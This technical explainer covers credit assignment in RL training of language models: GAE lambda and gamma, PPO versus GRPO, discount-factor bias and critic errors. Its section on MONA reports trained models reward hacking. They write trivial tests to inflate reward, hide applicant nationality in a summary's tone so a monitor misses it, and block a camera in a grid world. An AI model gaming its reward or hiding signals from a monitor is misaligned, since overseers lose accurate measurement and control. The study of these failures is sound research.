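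The harder tasks used simulated robots. A two-legged robot with 10 motors learned to run from batches of 50,000 steps, and over nine runs lambda between 0.96 and 0.99 gave the best results. After 1,000 updates, or 5.8 days of real time, the robot had a fast and stable gait. Schulman and colleagues tested fewer settings on the other two tasks because of the amount of computation required. For a four-legged robot, lambda = 0.96 beat both lambda = 0 and a baseline that depended only on the time step. For a robot learning to stand up from the floor, a critic always helped, but lambda = 0.96 and lambda = 1 performed about equally well.

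They found the bias of the one-step estimate "prohibitively large" in their setting. They acknowledge that other researchers had made one-step methods work with careful tuning, though on problems with far fewer state and action dimensions.

They concluded that a lambda between 0.9 and 0.99 usually works best, and 0.95 has become a common starting point, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The textbook's guide to the trade-off lists the bias at 0.95 as low. This is true when the critic's errors are brief but not when they last, as the weights in B show.

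The running robots also received a reward for forward speed at every step. An action's consequences began to appear in real rewards almost at once, so a short span of rewards was enough to capture many of them. A language model that receives one reward at the end of a long response has no earlier rewards that reflect its actions' effects.

### One lambda, many lengths

When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the credit for token t is lambda^(T−t), where T is the last token. At lambda = 0.95, the weight 100 tokens before the end is about 0.006. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAPO* that this decay is a problem for reasoning models, whose responses range from very short to extremely long, because a fixed lambda gives short responses too much variance and long ones too much bias.

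At gamma = 1, the weights on the critic's later errors never sum to more than 1, so the bias from those errors cannot exceed the largest of them, however long the sequence is. In a longer sequence, a larger share of the credit comes from the critic instead of the outcome.

A fixed lambda also has different effects at the two ends of one response. With five steps left at lambda = 0.95, the estimate that uses all the remaining rewards has a weight of 0.95^4, or 0.81, so the credit is nearly a Monte Carlo estimate. With 1,000 steps left, that estimate has practically no weight. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call the first effect tail-mass collapse, because all the weight GAE would give to estimates beyond the end of the episode goes to the longest available one. They correct the weights and report substantial gains on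 Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with a strong signal at the end. When the episode has ended rather than been cut off, the longest estimate uses no bootstrapping, so the extra weight on it increases variance but adds no bias.

Yue and colleagues adjust lambda to the length of the response. The weights that GAE puts on successive residuals, 1 + lambda + lambda^2 + …, add up to about 1/(1 − lambda). They require this sum to be proportional to the response length L, with a constant alpha, so that 1/(1 − lambda) = alpha L and

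lambda = 1 − 1/(alpha L)

The first token's credit then includes the final reward with weight (1 − 1/(alpha L))^L, which is close to e^(−1/alpha) for any long response, as Wei and colleagues derive. More generally, the weight is about e^(−f/alpha) for a token with a fraction f of the response still to come, so the balance between critic and outcome depends on the token's relative position in the response.

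| Response length L | Final reward's weight at first token, lambda = 0.95 | Same, lambda = 0.999 | lambda under the rule, alpha = 0.05 | lambda under the rule, alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 400 | about 10^−9 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−23 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

Yue and colleagues set alpha to 0.05. Their rule then gives the usual lambda of 0.95 at 400 tokens, and relies more on the critic for shorter responses and less for longer ones. For responses of 20 tokens or fewer it gives a lambda of zero or below, so an implementation needs a floor. The rule keeps the final reward's weight at the first token constant, but at only e^(−20), about two in a billion. The final reward's weight exceeds 0.37 only in the last 5% of the response. Early tokens therefore still get almost all their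 credit from the critic, although for a 10,000-token response the rule spreads credit over 500 tokens instead of the 20 that a fixed 0.95 gives.

The length-adaptive rule still had a large reported effect. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and tested it on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts. Their full method solved 60% of the problems, and the version without the rule solved 45%. Three runs of the full method each scored 60% or 61%, but the paper gives only one score for each version with a part removed. The quality of the critic mattered more than lambda. When the critic was not trained before the policy, the score fell to 11%, close to ordinary PPO's 5%. Qi and colleagues have since tested the rule in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*.

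### Why a larger batch cannot remove the bias

The best lambda also depends on how much data each update uses, because averaging over more data reduces noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues modeled this dependence and tested their model in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO at several settings of alpha with critic-free GRPO.

They judge an estimator by the direction of its update, because popular optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so its length has little effect on the size of the step. Two numbers describe an estimator of the policy gradient g. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between g and the estimator's average over many trajectories. It is 1 when the average points along g, and the hidden reward from critic errors can turn the average away from g. The noise scale nu is the variance of a single trajectory's estimate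 divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

Averaging B trajectories leaves the average vector unchanged and divides the variance by B. The mean squared length of the batch gradient is therefore (1 + nu/B) times the squared length of the average, while its mean component along g stays the same. Dividing the component by the typical length gives the expected cosine between the batch gradient and g:

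c / sqrt(1 + nu/B)

The approximation is good when the length of the batch gradient varies little from batch to batch. When B is much smaller than nu, the cosine is about c × sqrt(B/nu), so quadrupling the batch size roughly doubles it. At B = nu, the cosine is about 71% of c. It never exceeds c, because a larger batch reduces the noise but not the error in the average direction.

These invented numbers show how the ranking can change with batch size. Heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.90 and nu = 1,000, lightly bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.98 and nu = 1,500, and GRPO has c = 1 and nu = 4,000.

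| Batch size B | Heavily bootstrapped PPO | Lightly bootstrapped PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch of about 11,800 and lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 59,000. In general the crossover is at

B* = (c_PPO^2 nu_GRPO − c_GRPO^2 nu_PPO) / (c_GRPO^2 − c_PPO^2)

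The denominator shrinks as PPO's alignment approaches GRPO's, so bootstrapping less can delay the crossover even though it removes less noise.

### Where PPO lost its lead

The control experiments used two simulated tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (a running two-legged figure with six motors), with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps. Wei and colleagues gave the whole reward at the final step to imitate language-model training. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Both methods used the same policy objective, so the experiments compared how they assigned credit. PPO used the length-adaptive rule with alpha set to 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping), 0.5 or 1.5 (both light). These settings give the final reward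 a weight of 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively, at the first token of a long response.

The table shows the smallest batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, or from which PPO no longer led and the two finished tied.

| Task | Steps | PPO, alpha = 0.1 | PPO, alpha = 0.5 | PPO, alpha = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
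| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 | tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | tie from 16,384 | PPO ahead throughout |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | tie from 256 | PPO ahead throughout | PPO ahead throughout |
| Mathematics | varies | GRPO from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Terminal | varies | not tested | tie from 2,048 | tie from 2,048 |

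"Ahead throughout" means PPO still led at the largest batch tested. PPO with heavy bootstrapping did worse than GRPO in six of its seven settings and tied in the seventh. With light bootstrapping, GRPO overtook it only on the shorter control tasks.

On mathematics, with four responses per update, the best PPO variant averaged 43.0% over five test sets and GRPO averaged 40.3%. With 1,024 responses, GRPO reached 48.3% and heavily bootstrapped PPO reached 46.3%. Heavily bootstrapped PPO gained less than one point between batches of 256 and 4,096, which is consistent with a ceiling on alignment. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

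In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with lambda = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.004 of those for alpha = 1.5 at every batch size. Most of lightly bootstrapped PPO's gain over GRPO in these tasks therefore seems to have come from a state-dependent baseline, which adds no bias.

The critic also requires computing time. On the terminal tasks, PPO with alpha = 0.5 and 128 trajectories per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against GRPO's 342. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that added to this one run, PPO would have used less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 trajectories, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

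### Measuring the gradients directly

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues needed a nearly exact policy gradient for comparison. At each of many checkpoints in the control tasks, they froze the policy and sampled 8,192 trajectories from each of 256 starting states, or about two million trajectories per checkpoint. The gradients estimated from two independent halves of this data had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986. This implies that the gradient estimated from all the data has a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the exact gradient for those starting states.

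They estimated c and nu once, from batches of 65,536 trajectories, and used the formula to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum, where the fit was worst for the smallest batches.

In HalfCheetah, every PPO estimator was less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's from update 500 onwards, and the heavily bootstrapped ones lost more alignment as training continued. But PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic worsened both alignment and noise scale, so bootstrapping does not always give the noise reduction predicted by the uncorrelated-residual formula.

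GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes. At 4,032, a batch of 1,024 trajectories gives an expected cosine of only 0.45, and reaching 0.95 would take about 37,000. This fits the paper's proof that, for a final reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the basic Monte Carlo gradient grows at most linearly with episode length. The growth in noise also helps explain why critics remain useful on long tasks when trajectories are hard to collect.

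The evidence is weaker for language models than for the control tasks. Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise in this way only in the small control networks, and they used one starting model for each language task and one training seed for the terminal agents. The two language tasks differ in many ways besides length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. All the runs had a fixed number of updates, and the sizes of the policy and critic did not vary. A better gradient at a frozen policy doesn't guarantee a better result after many updates, because the two methods produce different policies during training.

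Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the grading tests. In mathematics, removing this information made little difference, changing validation scores by at most 0.9 points at every batch size they tried.

None of these experiments covers Yue and colleagues' setting. Their alpha of 0.05 bootstraps more heavily than any PPO variant in the comparison. Their updates used 512 responses, which falls between 256, where GRPO and the alpha = 0.1 variant tied on mathematics, and 1,024, where GRPO led. Yet their method beat the published scores of critic-free systems by 10 points or more. Their model was about ten times larger and their method changed six other parts of PPO, any of which could account for the difference.

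## What bias does the discount factor add, even with a perfect critic?

A gamma below 1 can bias the update even when the critic is exactly right, whereas a lambda below 1 biases it only when the critic is wrong. An exact critic predicts the discounted return, so GAE measures how each action affects discounted reward, even if the goal is total reward. Schulman and colleagues knowingly accepted this bias. Their goal was the undiscounted total, and they used gamma only to reduce noise. No choice of lambda removes the bias, because GAE still discounts the observed rewards even at lambda = 1.

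### What an action changes, and when

The response function shows which part of an action's effect the discount removes. For an action a_t in state s_t it is

chi(l) = E[r_{t+l} given s_t, a_t] − E[r_{t+l} given s_t]

The second term is the average when the policy picks the action. The sum of chi(l) over all l is the action's undiscounted advantage. With an exact critic, the expected value of GAE is instead the sum of gamma^l chi(l) over all l.

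The discount weights 1, gamma, gamma^2, … add up to 1/(1 − gamma), the horizon. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward three horizons away keeps about 5%. The bias is therefore small if an action's effects on reward die out within the horizon.

This was plausible for the simulated robots of 2015. The two-legged runner learned best with gamma between 0.99 and 0.995, which gives a horizon of 100 to 200 steps. Each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so the credit for a movement covered one to two seconds of running. On the pole-balancing task, the best values were 0.96 to 0.99, a horizon of 25 to 100 steps.

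### A smaller reward that comes sooner

Suppose action A brings a reward of 1 after 10 steps and action B brings a reward of 2 after 100 steps. Nothing else differs, and the critic is exact. At gamma = 0.99, the discounted rewards are 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90 for A and 2 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.73 for B, so the update favours A.

If the policy picks each action half the time, A's response function is +0.5 at l = 10 and −1 at l = 100. The sum is −0.5, so A is the worse action. With discounting, the sum becomes 0.5 × 0.904 − 1 × 0.366 = +0.09, which has the wrong sign. More data reduces the variance of the estimate but doesn't correct its sign.

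| gamma | Horizon in steps | Reward of 1 after 10 steps | Reward of 2 after 100 steps | Extra delay at which a doubled reward loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 17 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 69 steps |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 139 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 693 steps |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 2 | never |

Raising gamma to 0.995 fixes this example, but for any gamma below 1 a long enough delay brings the problem back.

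### The factor that most programs leave out

One could defend gamma by declaring the discounted return to be the real goal. The usual update is biased for that goal too, for a different reason. Discounting gives the same average return as an undiscounted episode that ends with probability 1 − gamma after every step. A decision at step t matters only if the episode gets that far, which has probability gamma^t. The policy gradient for the discounted goal is therefore the average of

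sum over t of gamma^t × A(s_t, a_t) × gradient of log pi(a_t | s_t)

Gamma appears twice in the discounted policy gradient, once inside the advantage and once as the factor gamma^t. Most implementations drop gamma^t. At gamma = 0.99, a decision at step 200 should count 13% as much as one at step 0, but these implementations weight the two equally.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that this factor was missing from several popular actor-critic methods whose inventors had claimed unbiased estimates. He derived corrected versions and compared them with the originals on a small task. The state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, the reward is highest when the action equals the state, and the policy must use the same average action in every state. Without discounting, the best average action is about 0.5. Discounting gives early states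 more weight, so the best value falls to about 0.45 at gamma = 0.995 and 0.01 at gamma = 0.5. The corrected methods found these lower values, while most of the uncorrected ones stayed near 0.5.

The uncorrected methods found the best answer to the undiscounted problem. In this task, an action affects only the immediate reward, so chi(l) is zero for l > 0 and the discount inside the advantage removes nothing. Leaving out gamma^t then weights every step equally, as the undiscounted goal requires. For tasks that never end, Thomas proved that the uncorrected methods follow the gradient of the average reward per step under a certain condition. That condition holds, for example, when the policy doesn't affect which states it visits, but in most tasks of interest the policy does affect them.

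### Why the usual update is not a gradient

Thomas left open whether the usual update maximizes some other sensible objective in general. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the update is not the gradient of any function when gamma is below 1.

Nota and Thomas give a counterexample with two states and a separate policy parameter for each. In the first state no action earns a reward, but the choice determines whether the agent reaches the second state, where one action earns a reward of 1. With gamma = 0, the update to the first parameter is always zero, because nothing in the first state changes the immediate reward. If the updates were the gradient of some function, that function would therefore not depend on the first parameter. But the update to the second parameter is proportional to how often the agent reaches the second state, which depends on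 the first parameter. This is a contradiction, so no such function exists. Nota and Thomas show that the contradiction disappears only at gamma = 1.

An update that doesn't follow the gradient of any objective can converge to a bad policy. Nota and Thomas construct a task where it converges to the worst available policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted goal. A simple task of the same kind has two states, and the policy must use the same action probabilities in both. In the first state, A earns 1 and B earns 0. In the second, B earns 2, and A earns nothing yet but leads to 100 later. At gamma = 0 the update compares only immediate rewards. A is better by 1 in the first state and B is better by 2 in the second, so training moves towards always choosing B. That policy earns 2 in total, whereas always choosing A earns 101. Always choosing B is also worse under the discounted goal,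 which at gamma = 0 counts only the first reward. The missing factor would have given the second state a weight of zero, and training would have moved towards always choosing A.

Setting gamma to 0 keeps the arithmetic short, but Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks produce the same failure with gamma at 0.99 or higher. The shared action probabilities are realistic because a neural network policy uses the same parameters in every state.

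Few users of these methods probably knew this. Nota and Thomas checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a widely used library that includes PPO. All of them used the uncorrected update, and only one of the eight original papers pointed out that it was biased.

### What happens when the factor is restored

Restoring gamma^t makes the update correct for the discounted goal, but the program then learns almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. At gamma = 0.99, a decision at step 500 gets a weight of 0.007. Thomas called his own corrected methods "of little practical value" until they could be made more data-efficient.

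Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, note that the waste is worst when late states resemble early ones. They instead weight each state by the average of gamma^t over all the agent's visits to it. If a state occurs at steps 0 and 100, the plain correction weights the two visits 1 and 0.37, while the averaged correction weights both 0.68. This keeps the expected update the same and lowers its variance. In practice, a third network has to learn these weights. PPO with the averaged correction matched or exceeded the original PPO on their benchmarks, whereas the plain correction had made PPO worse on a few tasks in earlier tests.

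Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, suggest that leaving the factor out can help because the later steps act as an auxiliary task that improves the network's representation of states.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, despite the mismatch, the uncorrected update still converges to the best discounted return if the policy is a table with separate entries for each state, every state can start an episode, and the updates contain no sampling noise. The example above doesn't meet these conditions because its two states had to share one set of probabilities. For neural networks, they prove that the gap between the corrected and uncorrected directions shrinks at least as fast as 1 − gamma as gamma approaches 1.

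They also trained small neural networks on three simple tasks, using GAE with lambda = 0.95 and 10 random seeds. The two versions learned more similarly as gamma approached 1. At lower gamma, the uncorrected version often learned faster. In all these results, the goal is to maximize the discounted return. A policy that is optimal by that measure can still choose the reward of 1 over the reward of 2.

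### When a shorter horizon helps

Setting gamma below 1 can help because a biased estimate with little noise can be more useful than an unbiased one that is mostly noise. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 after 10 steps, in a 1,000-step episode where every reward also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At lambda = 1 and gamma = 1, the noise in the action's credit has a standard deviation of about 16, and averaging it down to the size of the effect takes about 250 samples. At gamma = 0.99, the effect shrinks to 0.90, but the noise falls to about 3.5, so about 15 samples are enough.

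With an exact critic, this use of gamma would be unnecessary, because lambda could remove the noise without adding bias. The argument for a short horizon therefore depends on the critic being poor. That is likely when data are scarce, and an undiscounted critic is then also harder to train, because its targets contain the noise of the whole episode. Thomas notes that value estimates are known to converge faster at smaller gamma, but that a larger gamma tends to give smoother value functions, which a simple critic can fit more easily. Zhang and colleagues also treat discounting the critic for an undiscounted goal as a trade-off among bias, variance and the quality of the learned representation.

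### How gamma changes the effect of critic errors

Gamma also sets the scale of the values the critic has to predict. If the agent earns 1 at every step forever, a state's value is 1/(1 − gamma), which is 10 at gamma = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. An action that earns one extra point immediately adds 1 to the return in all three cases. A critic that is accurate to within a few percent can therefore be precise enough to rank actions at gamma = 0.9 but not at 0.999.

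Gamma also affects how far ahead the critic's errors matter. At lambda = 0.95, lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens their reach from about 17 steps to about 7. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of every state that follows one action by 5% and is right about the states that follow the others. At lambda = 0.95, that action gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.16 at gamma = 0.9, 4.2 at 0.99 and 49 at 0.999. Most of the increase comes from the larger values at higher gamma, and the rest comes from a larger share of the lasting error entering the advantage estimate. Real critics may not keep the same percentage error as gamma changes, but the example shows how raising gamma to reduce the bias from discounting can increase the bias from the critic.

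### Why language models usually train with gamma = 1

Language-model training commonly uses gamma = 1 because, when the only reward arrives at the end of a response, a discount mostly penalizes length. At gamma = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.90 at the first token if the response takes 100 tokens and 0.37 if it takes 1,000. A 100-token method that succeeds 40% of the time would then score 0.36, against 0.22 for a 1,000-token method that succeeds 60% of the time. With gamma = 1, each method's score is its success rate. The missing factor gamma^t is also 1 at every step, so the mismatch disappears.

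Values stay bounded here because the critic predicts a probability of success, which is between 0 and 1. But gamma no longer limits the noise from later tokens or how far critic errors spread. Only lambda limits them, and it is only partly effective against errors that persist across tokens.

An undiscounted objective also credits any early action that raises the final reward, however indirectly, including actions that make the reward easier to obtain without doing the task well.

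### A short horizon chosen for safety

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to gamma = 0. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later, so any foresight that training rewards comes from the overseer's judgement and not from observed outcomes. In GAE, gamma = 0 would reduce the credit to r_t − V-hat(s_t), so the critic would be only a baseline and its errors could not bias the update at any lambda.

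They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which raised its measured reward while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The short-horizon model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

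In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where a monitor did not detect it. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the short-horizon model's performance did not change.

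The third was a grid world in which the agent could block a camera with one box to collect the reward for two. An agent trained with a horizon of one step did not do this, and the hack became more likely as the horizon grew. With an unreliable overseer, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the hack.

The protection does nothing against hacks that take a single step, such as code that returns the answers the tests expect. It can also reduce performance, because the agent will not learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize. It fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the loan model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signalling came back. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and their language-model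 tests had only two steps per episode.

They also distinguish a strict cutoff from an ordinary discount. A discount reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so a large enough reward can still outweigh its delay. At gamma = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away outweighs an immediate reward of 1 if it is larger than about 150. A cutoff gives no direct weight to rewards beyond it. With a cutoff of several steps, though, those rewards still shape how the agent acts later, and so can affect earlier actions indirectly.

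## Where do lasting critic errors come from?

Fitting a critic is regression, which averages away the noise in its targets given enough data. Lasting errors have other causes. The targets may be wrong on average, the true value may have changed since the critic was last trained, or the network may be unable to represent it. These causes can act together, and each can produce errors that keep their sign along a branch, the kind that B passes on to the policy.

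### The policy changes and the critic follows

Every policy update changes the true values, and the critic adjusts only afterwards. The standard training loop always has some lag, because it estimates each batch's advantages with a critic last trained on data from the previous policy.

Suppose each policy update raises the chance of success from some kind of state by d, and each refit closes a fraction f of the gap between the critic's prediction and the true value. The gap stops growing when it reaches d/f, because each refit then removes as much as each policy update adds. With d = 0.002 and f = 0.1, the critic's predictions for these states stay 0.02 too low for as long as the policy keeps improving there. That error is larger than the 0.016 by which a typical token changed the chance of success in the earlier example of a 1,000-token response. Predictions are furthest below the true values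 where the policy is improving fastest, so newly learned skills look less valuable than they are. Where the policy is getting worse, predictions are too high.

The gap can be very large at the start of training. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a critic copied from the policy's starting checkpoint, and gave the critic ten training steps before the first policy update. After those ten steps, the variance of the critic's errors was still about four times the variance of the outcomes on mathematics problems, and about six times on problems where the model could also run Python code. A constant prediction would have done better, and the critic needed another 20 to 26 steps to match one. A critic copied from a reward model has errors of a different kind, which the next section covers. The *Li²SAO* system also trains while it generates, so one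 response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy, and its outcome is then not a fair sample of the value under any single version.

The critic's input normally doesn't identify the policy being judged, so the critic has to learn about that policy from its training data. Mathematical skill alone is not enough to predict how often a particular policy will solve a problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, GPT-5 estimated the chance that a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model would finish a partial solution correctly. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt stated the smaller model's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on that model's actual outcomes reached 0.051 with the same hints.

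### Different states, one prediction

If the critic's internal representation does not separate two states, it has to give both the same value. The prediction that minimizes squared error is then the average of the two true values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy visits both states equally, the prediction is 0.5 and the errors are −0.4 and +0.4. If the policy visits the worse state nine times as often, the prediction falls to 0.18 and the errors become −0.72 and +0.08. The errors differ by 0.8 in both cases because their difference always equals the difference between the true values. This difference biases the update, and more data does not reduce it.

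Suppose two actions lead to these two states, and the critic cannot separate the branches until the reward arrives K steps later. It predicts the same value for both, so by the formula from the A/B example the credit gap is lambda^K × 0.8. The policy still learns the right preference, but from only a fraction lambda^K of the difference in outcome, which is 0.6% at lambda = 0.95 and K = 100.

A language-model critic receives the whole text, so it can in principle tell any two states apart, but it may still be unable to compute how their values differ. A standard critic computes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Bringing Value Models Back* cites theoretical work that constructs tasks whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Researchers widely believe that a fixed-depth pass cannot solve all such problems, even in a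 much wider network. This is a worst-case argument, so it does not show that judging a half-finished algebra solution is one of the hard cases.

The same paper's experiment is more persuasive because it rules out the other explanations. The policy was frozen, so the critic could not lag behind it, and the targets were Monte Carlo returns, so they contained no predictions. Critics from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds per size, ended with similar errors, and the results at every size varied sharply from seed to seed. On problems like those in training, the standard critic's mean squared error was 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Critics that wrote out reasoning before giving a number had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as size increased. This fits the view that a single pass does too little computation.

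Some of the error also seems to come from the critic's initialization. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried to cancel errors by averaging two small critics, a standard technique in robotics and games, but it helped little. Both critics came from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in their output layers. After training on the same data, they behaved almost identically, so they made the same mistakes. This seems at odds with the large differences between seeds in *Bringing Value Models Back*, but the two experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared two critics' predictions while a policy was training, whereas *Bringing Value Models Back* compared the final errors of critics fitted to a frozen policy.

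Optimization may also contribute to lasting critic errors. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, argue that value networks for simulated robots get stuck in local optima. They searched for better critics among randomly perturbed copies of the current one, and the resulting policies achieved higher returns.

### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

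With gamma = 1 and a single reward at the end, the critic's bootstrapped target for the state before token t, V-hat(s_t) + A_t, is a weighted average. The final reward has weight lambda^(T−t), where T is the last token, and the remaining weight, 1 − lambda^(T−t), is on the critic's own earlier predictions for the states in between. The same factor therefore shrinks the final reward's contribution to both the policy's advantage estimate and the critic's training target.

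If the critic overrates every state of a long response by the same amount c, one refit that matches the expected targets exactly leaves an error of c × (1 − lambda^(T−t)) at token t. This error is zero at the last token (t = T), where the target is the reward itself, and still close to c far from the end. Each later refit uses the partly corrected predictions and moves the correction further back, by about 1/(1 − lambda) tokens on average, which is 20 tokens at lambda = 0.95.

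| Lambda in the critic's targets | Weight of the final reward 1,000 tokens before the end | Refits until the error there has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,001 |
| 0.95 | about 10^−23 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These counts assume a frozen policy and a perfect fit at each refit. In practice, refits are partial and the policy changes between them, so the correction arrives later and describes an earlier policy. Using more responses in each batch doesn't change the counts, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

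### Predictions outside the possible range

With a 0-or-1 reward, every true value lies between 0 and 1, but most critics end in a linear layer that can output any number. Qi and colleagues identify this mismatch as a cause of unstable training.

Suppose the critic's prediction rises from 0.9 to 1.3 after some token. That token gets a residual of +0.4, although its true advantage cannot exceed 1 minus the true value of the preceding state. If the prediction stays at 1.3 and the response turns out to be correct, the last token gets a residual of 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which penalizes it for finishing a correct answer. Bootstrapped targets preserve the error because a weighted average of 1.3 and 1 is still above 1, so the next refit trains the critic towards an impossible value.

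Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound training method should reach a reward close to 1. With a linear output and lambda = 0.99, the critic's predictions left the range and training was unstable. When they passed the output through a function that confines it to the range, the extreme predictions disappeared and the reward approached 1. On a set of about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the model's score on a held-out competition. A bound rules out only impossible values, so a critic can still predict 0.9 for a state whose true value is 0.

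### Early measurements on simulated robots

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked how well critics fit the true value function. They trained PPO and trust region policy optimization on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with 2,048 steps per update, gamma = 0.99 and lambda = 0.95. The critics were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on bootstrapped targets.

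The critics predicted those targets well, even on held-out data, but on the same data they were off by about 50% relative to the true value function. On their training data, their error relative to the observed returns was small, so they had fitted the states in their batch without learning a function that held for other states the same policy visits. The comparison with the true value function may overstate the error somewhat, because the graphs label the reference values as returns, which are noisy unless many are averaged.

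Ilyas and colleagues also tested such a critic as a baseline. It reduced the variance of the gradient only modestly compared with no baseline, and much less than a near-exact value function fitted to five million steps from the current policy. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A critic that is off by half can therefore still be useful as a baseline, where its errors add no bias.

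### Checking a language-model critic with rollouts

Wang and colleagues sampled many continuations of the same partial response to measure the effect of single tokens, and the same method can test a critic. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used it on the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model during PPO training on competition mathematics. At each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations and took the share of correct answers as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

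Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It rated some hopeless states as promising and some promising ones as hopeless, and its errors grew as a solution went on. They suggest that the opening steps of a solution resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. If so, the critic is least reliable where the text is most specific to the current attempt.

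For the policy, the critic's ranking of alternatives matters more than its absolute accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the step that truly had it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. An estimate from a handful of rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy on the same test. The critic's poor ranking therefore cannot be due only to the candidates having similar values, although most reasoning steps do barely change the chance of success.

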